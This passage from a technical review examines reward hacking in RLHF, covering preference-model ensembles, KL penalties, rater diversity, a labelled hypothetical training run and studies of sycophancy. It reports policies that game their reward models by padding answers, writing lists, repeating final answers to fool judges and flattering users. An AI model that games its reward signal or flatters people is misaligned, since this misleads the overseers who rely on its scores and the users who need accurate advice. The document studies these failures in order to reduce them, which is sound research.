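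Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the equivalent for numerical scores. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

A panel of J judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is as good as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. If ρ is positive, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are.

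They also bound the damage from selection. In best-of-n sampling with K responses, the winner's mean score overstates its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, provided that the errors have light tails and average zero. The table gives this limit for σ = 1 and K = 1,000:

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Limit on average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
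| 1 | – | 1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Five judges with independent errors cut the limit by more than half, but even a hundred judges cut it by less than a third when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Disagreement between judges is a poor guide to the errors they share, because as those errors become more correlated, the judges disagree less and their average becomes less reliable. With five judges, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5 lowers the expected variance of scores within the panel from 0.8 to 0.4, but raises the variance of the error in their mean from 0.2 to 0.6.

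If five judges all score a padded answer one point above a short one, the padded answer may be one point better, or it may be no better and all five judges may have overrated it by one point. The scores are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the panel rather than further analysis of the scores.

### Two tests of ensembles

An ensemble is a set of preference models whose scores a developer combines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgment. The five models trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting weights of their output layer and the order of the data. One version of the experiment reversed 25% of the labels to imitate inconsistent raters.

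They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores. Mean scoring takes the average, worst-case scoring takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models.

For example, suppose all five models give a sound answer 2 points, while an exploiting answer gets 9 points from one model and 1 point from each of the others. Mean scoring selects the exploiting answer, which averages 2.6 against 2. Its worst-case score is 1, and its mean minus half the variance is about −2.5. The sound answer scores 2 on both measures, so both cautious rules select it.

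With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither of the cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores led to overoptimization, but averaging the scores did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with optimizing a single preference model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%).

In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single preference model, eliminating it required a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

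Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses that some of the models overrated, which is how exploitation should work if the argument for varied judges is right.

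Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the texts each model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 preference models per task and size. They combined these into ensembles whose members had different pretraining and ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

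On ordinary test data, the 25 models were about equally accurate at choosing the better of two summaries, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Models with the same pretraining shared more errors. When one model selected a response, models with the same pretraining scored it higher than models with different pretraining did. The split-data check by Bai and colleagues would miss many of these errors if both of its models shared pretraining.

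Varying pretraining also improved the results of optimization. In a best-of-n test on summaries of Reddit posts, summaries selected with a single preference model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger T5 preference model. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only fine-tuning and to 90% with one that varied pretraining. In reinforcement learning, scores from the larger model sometimes fell as training continued. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles that varied pretraining.

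Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies wrote. They found five changes in the policies' answers that the ensembles had failed to prevent:

- For an assistant trained to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
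- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Fewer of these news summaries contained numbers, which avoids factual errors by leaving facts out.

Cautious scoring does little to correct a bias that all the models share. Suppose five preference models have learned to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for every extra hundred words. If a policy adds a thousand useless words, their scores rise by 9 to 11 points. The worst-case score rises by 9, and subtracting half the variance removes only 0.25 points from the average gain of 10.

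### Reconciling the results

The source of the errors probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for all five models to learn. Each model fitted them somewhat differently, and combining the scores reduced the error. Combining scores helped more when the labels were noisy, which fits this explanation. In the summarization data used by Eisenstein and colleagues, people had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. All five models learned both preferences, and training amplified them.

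The studies also tested for different things. A gold score can keep rising while the policy's outputs develop an odd pattern, especially if the gold model also rewards that pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on the preference data, than when it was the larger T5 model, which was.

The lists suggest that not every shared error comes from the raters. Preferred and rejected answers in the preference data contained lists equally often, so the raters showed no clear preference for them. Yet three of the five policies trained against single models wrote lists about half the time, as did the policy trained against the ensemble. Something other than a direct preference for lists must have caused this, perhaps a feature of the data that often accompanies lists or a bias in the models themselves. A more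 varied pool of raters might not have changed it.

### Later tests of varied models

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for sources of variety that need less. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small set of added weights. Each ensemble had five sets of added weights, amounting to 1–5% of the model's parameters.

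The members of ordinary LoRA ensembles were too similar. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training, so it could not distinguish good new responses from those of an overoptimized policy. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that pushed the members' weights apart. Disagreement then rose more gradually as the policy moved away from the reference model.

Even with this more varied ensemble, training on the mean score led to clear overoptimization in a summarization task. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models eliminated the overoptimization. As in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a gold model had labelled the comparisons for this task, so the labels contained no human bias that all the models could learn. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can be too large for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

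Another approach puts the variety inside one preference model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a model eight times, trained the copies to handle different inputs, and then averaged their weights into a single model that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. In PPO training with a small KL penalty, the better versions of this merged model generally reached higher gold scores than four-model ensembles with mean, worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scoring. Their gold scores still fell after peaking, though much less than with an ordinary preference model.

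If this result holds up, variety among judges can help even when the policy trains on a single score that doesn't show when they disagree. But the baselines were weak. On one test of helpfulness, the ordinary preference model chose the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The gold model had also trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the same errors.

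Judges from different companies can also share weaknesses. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. Its reward came from language models that estimated the probability that its answer was correct, without seeing the right answer. When the policy judged itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and state that no other conclusion was possible.

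The researchers then averaged the judgments of four models: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed again, because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

This happened even though the method gave dissenting judges a lot of weight. It averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, so if three judges were 99% sure that an answer was correct and the fourth was 1% sure, the combined reward was equivalent to a probability of 31%, compared with 75% for an ordinary average. The published training objective has no KL penalty, so the result does not contradict Coste and colleagues' finding that an ensemble works best with a small one. When the policy judged itself, showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

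Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four preference models provided only about as much independent information as 1.5 independent models would, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.56 between the four models' errors. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another preference model's scores, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all four share.

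A separate test used every possible combination of five judges to choose among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). About 44 problems had a correct answer among their 32 candidates, but mean scoring chose one for only 12 problems, and worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring each did so for 13. Using several judges helped slightly, but no method of combining them was clearly better than the others.

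### Varying the raters

All these experiments varied the models. No published experiment appears to have varied the number or diversity of the people whose ratings train a language model's preference model and then measured overoptimization. A direct test could train one preference model on 20,000 comparisons from 20 people and another on 20,000 from 1,000 people. Researchers would then optimize a policy against each and have people from neither group compare the policies' answers at several checkpoints.

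The closest evidence from language models uses simulated raters. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) imitates human disagreement in two ways, by switching between different simulated annotators and by reversing some labels at random. Most of the overoptimization in best-of-n sampling came from the random reversals, and 25% was the lowest reversal rate tested that caused it. Differences between the simulated annotators seem to contribute less to overoptimization than random mistakes do, but the test does not show that these differences protect against reward hacking.

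In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of human raters, though for simulated robots instead of language models. People watched pairs of short clips of robots walking or running and chose the better one. The researchers trained preference models on the same total number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. They then used each preference model to train a policy and measured the policy's performance with the benchmark's own reward.

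As the pool of raters grew, the policies trained with all three conventional preference models got worse. PrefMoE, the researchers' own method, combines four scoring components ("experts") and weights them separately for each clip. Its results hardly changed with the size of the pool. With 10 raters, it performed about the same as the best conventional model, but with 100 it scored 84.3, compared with that model's 77.4.

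Yuan and colleagues conclude that a single model struggles to combine conflicting criteria, such as a steady gait and fast forward movement, while several experts can each learn a different one. They also tested the models by reversing additional labels at random, which does not represent anyone's criteria. PrefMoE lost 3.4 points for every extra 10% of labels reversed, while the best conventional model lost 6.8, so some of PrefMoE's advantage with a larger pool may come from general resistance to inconsistent labels.

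The decline need not contradict the earlier calculation that favoured spreading labels over more people. That calculation measured closeness to the population's average opinion, whereas the robot benchmark has its own fixed definition of success, so satisfying a wider range of people would not in itself raise a policy's score. The experiment therefore measures one harm of mixing conflicting ratings but not the main benefit of a representative pool. It also did not check whether quality fell as the proxy score rose, so it is not a test of reward hacking.

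### Keeping disagreement or averaging it away

Even if 500 raters have very different weaknesses, developers usually train a single preference model on their judgments. The policy can then exploit an error in that model's score without fooling the 500 raters.

Training five preference models on the pooled ratings does not recover the raters' disagreement. In the college-grant example, five models with enough data would all learn nearly the same score difference, even though the raters split 80 to 20. Disagreement within such an ensemble mainly shows where the models have too little data.

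To use raters' disagreement as a warning, a developer has to preserve it, for example by training a separate preference model for each group of raters or by predicting a range of scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a simple simulation of this with three artificial annotators. One gives stable rewards close to the true ones, one mildly favors states designed as traps, and one rates these traps erratically. The more their rewards differ, the more the method reduces the reward. Because the annotators disagree about the traps by design, the simulation cannot show whether real raters would disagree about the responses that a policy learns to exploit.

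There is fairly good evidence that using varied preference models reduces reward hacking when a developer keeps their scores separate. Several experiments found less overoptimization with ensembles than with single models, although the models were small and another model often defined true quality. The evidence for treating disagreement among the models as a warning is weaker. Doing so clearly helped in the experiments by Coste and by Zhai, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that plain averaging usually did about as well. The claim that varied human raters would also help is an untested extrapolation.

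There is much less evidence that averaging varied ratings into one score makes reward hacking worse, and it comes mainly from the robot experiment, which did not measure reward hacking. Recruiting a narrower pool because of that result would be a mistake, since the pool error could easily outweigh any gain in consistency. A developer worried about reward hacking can keep the varied pool and spend part of the budget on several preference models, built on different pretrained models where possible.

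## Using both measures in one training run

Developers usually combine a KL penalty with varied raters in the same run, and the two measures interact. Even if the raters hold many views, the trained policy can give almost everyone the majority's answer. How often other views appear depends on the strength of the penalty and on the answers the reference model tends to give.

### How a 60–40 split becomes a uniform policy

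Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the reference model gives each equally often. The best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Putting this into the formula for the penalized optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the policy gives A 98.3% of the time.

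*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for both RLHF and DPO, and gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 split leads to a policy that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

Recruiting more raters doesn't change this. With a weak penalty, the make-up of the pool mostly determines which answer wins, and the losing answer almost disappears, whichever one it is. A weak penalty also magnifies errors caused by an unrepresentative pool. In the earlier example of a pool with too many young people, informal answers scored 0.25 points too high. That error multiplies the odds of an informal answer by 1.3 at β = 1 and by 12 at β = 0.1.

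The KL distance is a weak warning sign of this change, because moving from an even split to giving A every time adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. To notice the change, a developer has to take a set of contested prompts, sample several answers to each, and count how often each view appears.

Reproducing the raters' split is not always desirable. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question, a policy that matches them is wrong 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues point out that favouring the majority can remove random error, much as a majority vote does. A weak penalty therefore suits disagreements that come from mistakes, and a stronger one suits differences in taste or values, but an ordinary run applies the same β to both.

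### When the reference model outweighs the raters

A strong penalty has the opposite risk. If the reference model rarely gives the answer most raters want, the policy will rarely give it either. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives answer A, which 60% of raters prefer, for three different reference models:

| β | Reference gives A 10% of the time | Reference gives A 50% of the time | Reference gives A 90% of the time |
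|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 55.1% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 60.0% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

No single β reproduces the raters' split on all three. Matching the split requires a β of about 0.16 if the reference model gives A 10% of the time and a β of 1 if it gives A half the time. If it gives A 90% of the time, no β works, because the scores can only raise that share.

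A strong penalty can also waste the effort of recruiting better raters. Suppose a narrow pool preferred B to A by 60 to 40, and better recruitment reversed the split. If the reference model gives A 10% of the time, the policy's share of A at β = 1 would rise only from 7% to 14%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy gives almost no weight to minority preferences. They show that this can happen even at β = 1 and with a perfect preference model, if the reference model assigns one answer a much higher probability than the others. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same family, such as χ², does not remove the bias.

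Xiao and colleagues also checked how lopsided reference models' probabilities are. For each prompt, they sampled two answers and computed the probability of one relative to the other. With Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the result was usually close to 0 or 1, while the preference models' predictions were spread much more evenly. They suggest that answer length may explain this. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have far lower probabilities.

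This evidence probably overstates the problem for users. The exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability, but thousands of other wordings may express the same view. The total probability of all these wordings is what matters to a user, and the researchers did not measure it.

### Does the penalty cause the loss of variety?

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty preserves variety or reduces it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as a common way to maintain variety, but also cites work that attributes the loss of variety to it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety declined continuously without a penalty. With one, a reasonably capable model kept some of its variety but was less accurate on the training problems. Slocum and Xiao, however, both attribute the loss of variety to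 the penalty.

The two sides mostly use different baselines. Without any penalty, the best policy in the 60–40 example always gives A, so a penalty of any strength preserves more variety than none. But at the usual strengths, it preserves much less than the raters' split would justify. Maximizing the score creates the pressure towards uniformity, and it seems misleading to blame the penalty for failing to stop it. The penalty causes a different distortion by pulling the policy towards whatever the reference model already favoured.

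GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the whole objective in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, an answer that scores 0.1 points higher than an otherwise equal one becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely. Two answers with the same score keep their relative frequency from the reference model at every β, so weakening the penalty never helps a rare answer catch up with a common one with the same score. Reversing the roles of the two models in the KL term doesn't generally solve the problem either.

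Training can also reduce the variety of outputs more than these formulas predict. In a simulation in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the policy was too simple to represent the ideal distribution exactly. Across eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs rose from 25–42% to nearly 100%, while the variety of outputs collapsed. The effect may be weaker in larger language models, which are far more flexible.

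### Replacing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the policy match the preference model's predictions whatever the reference model's habits. If R(π) is the term added to a response's score, the policy maximizes the sum of π(r + R(π)) over all responses. At the best policy, r plus the derivative of πR(π) must be the same for every response. Matching requires π to be proportional to $e^r$, so r equals log π plus a constant. The derivative of πR(π) must therefore equal −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The objective becomes

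$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

This matching regularization rewards variety directly and does not use the reference model. In the 60–40 example, the policy gives A 60% of the time for all three reference models.

The new term produced gibberish when applied to real text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Lowering a nonsense string's score by 20 points makes it 500 million times less likely, but there are far more than 500 million such strings, so the model can still be likely to produce one of them. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to responses whose reference probability was above a threshold and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

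The measure of success was the KL distance between the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled answers and the preference model's predictions. At β = 1, the revised method reduced this distance from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. At β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the best result for Llama-2-7B was a reduction from 1.53 to 1.33.

At β = 1, Llama's policy agreed more closely with the preference model, but its average answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254, and its entropy, the researchers' measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The main metric does not measure whether people with minority views would find the answers better.

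Slocum and colleagues kept the reference model but split the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with strength α, rewards variety. The other, with strength β, rewards answers that the reference model considers likely. The optimal policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p(y)^{1/\alpha},$$

where p is the share of raters who prefer the answer. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy gives A 55%, 60% or 65% of the time for the three reference models in the table. An ordinary penalty with β = 1 gives 14%, 60% or 93%.

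Setting α = 1 reduced quality, and a value between β and 1 worked best. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may be one reason. Another may be that a weaker influence from the reference model allows more nonsense. In tests with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with more random word choice. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it beat ordinary DPO by 10%, but ordinary DPO was better on easy and medium problems. These tests support using the method to get varied answers, but they do not measure whether the answers appear in the same proportions as raters' views.

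GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the scores so that all answers above a chosen threshold become equally likely. They report better quality and variety for both language models and models that propose chemical compounds. But the method risks worsening reward hacking, because it makes rare, high-scoring answers more likely, and exploits are often rare and high-scoring. With a threshold of 2 in the earlier three-response example, both the good response and the exploiting one qualify. The method would then raise the exploiting response's share from 9% to 35% at β = 1, but lower it from 88% to 43% at β = 0.5.

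Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy against each preference model in a calibrated set, which avoids having to choose a single β for this purpose. Each policy can nearly always give the answer its own preference model scores highest, and picking a policy at random still produces A about 60% of the time.

### Asking for the other answer

A uniform default would matter less if users could ask for a different view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users can do this. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models towards each side of six such differences, one side at a time, and set aside all questions about work and family for testing.

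Models fine-tuned on example answers chose the trained side on nearly all test questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also got worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. In RLHF and DPO, this decline was larger when the KL penalty was weaker. It also appeared in answers the models wrote in their own words, though later in training.

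In most of the failures, the model could also no longer tell which of the two answers expressed the requested view. Further training only on questions about which answer expressed a given view restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer can therefore keep a clear default and separately repair how the model responds to instructions.

In most of these runs, every training label favoured the same side, a much stronger signal than a 60–40 split. But a weak KL penalty turns a 60–40 split into an almost one-sided target, so a milder version of the same loss seems plausible. Dierking and colleagues did not design the experiment to describe deployed models, which learn from many objectives at once.

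They also propose setting the mix of views directly. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, a language model identifies the view in each answer, and training maximizes the usual objective while staying close to that mix. In theory, this changes how often each view appears but not which answers the policy is most likely to give within each view. A developer could then use a weak penalty to improve quality without losing the minority's view, provided someone can list the views in advance and the language model identifies them correctly.

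### Repeated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, whose study of repeated preference training found that the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, also compared ways of running the rounds. In each round, they collected 1,000 new comparisons and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with β = 0.0001. They repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds.

Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round this gave the preference model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the benefit probably came from more data. But fresh answers also helped without a larger dataset, since using only the newest 1,000 comparisons kept the gold score positive at distances where the first-round policy's score had become negative.

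Averaging the scores or weights of old and new preference models did no better than using the newest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score had, by the fourth round, come close to the results from combined data.

Restarting from the original policy worked best. Continuing from the last policy failed partly because that policy had already lost much of its variety. Starting partway between the previous round's first and last policies gave steady improvement, but it did not recover the most overoptimized runs or work as well as restarting.

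Restarting also helps preserve minority answers if the reference model is reset to the original too. In the 60–40 example at β = 1, each round then ends with A at 60%. If each round instead uses the previous policy as its reference, A's share reaches 84% after four rounds and 98.3% after ten, and a single round at β = 0.1 also gives 98.3%.

A policy that almost always gives the same answer also produces poor data for the next round. If it gives A 98.3% of the time, only about 34 of 1,000 randomly sampled pairs will contain both A and B, compared with half at the start. Only those pairs provide information about the choice between the two answers. Developers who want to keep learning about that choice need to add the minority's answer to some pairs deliberately.

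Retraining the preference model reduces its errors on unfamiliar responses, because raters judge the answers the policy now gives. If the same raters return, retraining does not reduce the errors they share, and they may repeat those errors on the new answers. The experiments could not test either problem because they used a gold model instead of human raters.

### A working order

The following order lets each step inform the next:

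1. Choose the population the model should serve, and decide on which kinds of prompts its disagreements should show in the answers.
2. Recruit raters to match that population and set some aside for testing. Keep a small second group unused until the end, because choosing β by the test group's judgments tunes the policy to that group.
3. Have the training raters compare the reference model's own answers, along with some deliberately varied ones. Fit the preference model, and check how well it predicts the test raters' choices before training a policy.
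4. Train policies at several values of β from the same starting point and save checkpoints.
5. Ask both groups of raters to compare the checkpoints' answers with the starting model's. Check facts against reliable sources, and count how often each view appears on contested prompts.
6. Collect new comparisons of the best policy's answers, add them to the old ones, retrain the preference model and restart from the original policy.
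7. Repeat until the test raters no longer see an improvement larger than the margin of error.

If an error in the rater pool is found after step 5, the process has to return to step 2, because sweeping β again would only change how strongly the policy follows the wrong preferences.

### Finding the likely cause

The table compares a policy with an earlier checkpoint or with a policy trained under a stronger penalty. A dash means the result does not affect the diagnosis.

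| Proxy score | Training raters' fresh judgments | Held-out raters' judgments | Checked correctness | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fall | – | – | Unfamiliar-response error |
| Rises | Rise | Fall | – | Pool error |
| Rises | Rise | Rise | Falls | Shared error |
| Barely moves | Barely move | Barely move | Barely moves | Penalty too strong, or too little training |

For unfamiliar-response error, the developer can use an earlier checkpoint or a larger β right away, but the lasting remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers. For pool error, the developer should find out which held-out raters disagree and recruit more people like them. For shared error, the developer needs to base the reward partly on information other than raters' opinions.

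The table lists possible causes, and several problems can occur together. Unfamiliar-response error usually lowers the held-out raters' approval too, which can hide a pool error until the preference model improves. Pool error can also be present from the start, when held-out raters approve of a policy but less than training raters do. None of these rows can be used to detect an exaggerated majority, since most raters in both groups may be happy with the result, so detecting one requires the count of answers on contested prompts.

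### An invented run

Suppose a developer trains a general assistant with comparisons from 400 people recruited online. A polling company chooses another 100 people, matched to the adult population, for testing. The developer trains three policies. For each policy, both groups make 1,000 comparisons between its answers and the starting model's. The developer also asks each policy 1,000 factual questions and samples its answers to prompts on which raters split 60 to 40.

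| | Starting model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL distance (nats) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Gain in proxy score | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Training raters who prefer the policy | – | 66% | 71% | 55% |
| Held-out raters who prefer the policy | – | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| Correct factual answers | 82% | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Majority's answer on contested prompts | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

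When β drops from 0.25 to 0.1, the proxy score rises by three points, but the training raters' approval falls from 71% to 55%. The preference model learned these raters' taste, so the likely cause is unfamiliar-response error.

When β falls from 0.5 to 0.25, training raters approve more and held-out raters approve less, which suggests pool error. The gap between the groups grows from 3 points to 13. With 1,000 comparisons per group, the standard error of that change is about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

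The developer then looks at age. People over 55 make up 10% of the training group and 30% of the held-out group. At β = 0.25, 41% of the older held-out raters and 65% of the younger ones prefer the policy. If the held-out group had the same age mix as the training group, its approval would rise from 58% to about 63%. Age therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 13-point gap, and recruiting older raters would probably leave much of the gap. The rest might come from education, or from overfitting to the individual training raters.

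The held-out raters like the policy at β = 0.5 most of the three. Both groups of raters prefer it to the starting model, even though it gives five percentage points fewer correct answers. That suggests the groups share an error, perhaps a liking for confident answers. The error was present before the other two problems became visible, and a developer who looked only at raters' approval would have missed it.

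For the second round, the developer recruits more older people and more people without degrees, collects 8,000 comparisons of the new policies' answers, and restarts from the original model. At β = 0.25, 73% of training raters and 69% of held-out raters now prefer the policy. At β = 0.1, the training raters' approval has risen from 55% to 68%. Better recruitment and fresh comparisons have reduced the errors they can correct. However, correct answers at β = 0.25 remain at 75% because the raters still prefer answers that are more often wrong. The policy also still gives the majority's answer to contested prompts 84% of the time, because the mix of views depends on β and the reference model, which have not changed.

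## Errors that all raters share

In the invented run, the share of correct factual answers stayed at 75% after better recruitment and fresh comparisons, because both groups of raters still preferred answers that were more often wrong. Recruiting different raters cannot remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and the earlier variance calculation shows that recruiting more raters cannot remove it either.

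Majority votes can make a shared error worse because they exaggerate whatever most raters prefer. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of choosing an accurate answer over a false one that sounds better, a majority of eleven raters will choose the accurate answer only 25% of the time.

The KL penalty offers little resistance when the reference model already shows the behaviour. If 30% of its replies flatter the user and training raises this to 90%, leaving relative probabilities within each group unchanged, the KL distance is

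$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} = 0.989 - 0.195 = 0.79 \text{ nats}.$$

A reply that starts at one in a million would need about 12 nats to reach 90%.

Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can make a model flatter much more often if the KL penalty is weak. If flattering replies score Δ points higher than the rest, the optimum under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies their odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Raising the share of flattering replies from 30% to 90% multiplies their odds by 21, which takes a score advantage of β ln 21. At β = 1 that is about 3 points, which the preference model would learn if 95% of raters preferred the flattering reply. At β = 0.1 it is about 0.3 points, and 58% of raters would be enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process, in which preference data skews the scores and the skewed scores change the model's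 behaviour.

### Flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in several assistants trained with human feedback and looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They fitted a regression to see which of 23 features predicted the raters' choices between answers. All else equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

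Stronger evidence that people like flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other readers had judged that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

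They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the flattering version of the chatbot became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

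None of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues measured significantly changed the strength of these preferences. A developer who balanced a pool of raters on those traits would probably still collect ratings that favour flattery. The participants were all English speakers in one country, though. Each reply either endorsed or criticized, so the experiments do not show how people would rate something in between.

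Preference datasets show a weaker pattern. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of test items. They applied it to Anthropic's data, to Community Alignment and to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. In most pairs where the two answers differed, people had chosen the more agreeable one, but not by much. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to those margins, for a reference model that starts with 30% agreeable replies:

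| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Agreeable replies at β = 1 | Agreeable replies at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 38% | 94% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 38% | 94% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 32% | 54% |

This calculation is rough because it assumes that the preference model learns exactly this margin and that nothing else about the answers matters. But it suggests that a weak preference in the data can still dominate a policy trained with a small KL penalty.

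Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that much of this agreement was appropriate. When the user had made a correct factual claim, the more agreeable answer won by 14 to 15 percentage points in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. When the user had made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

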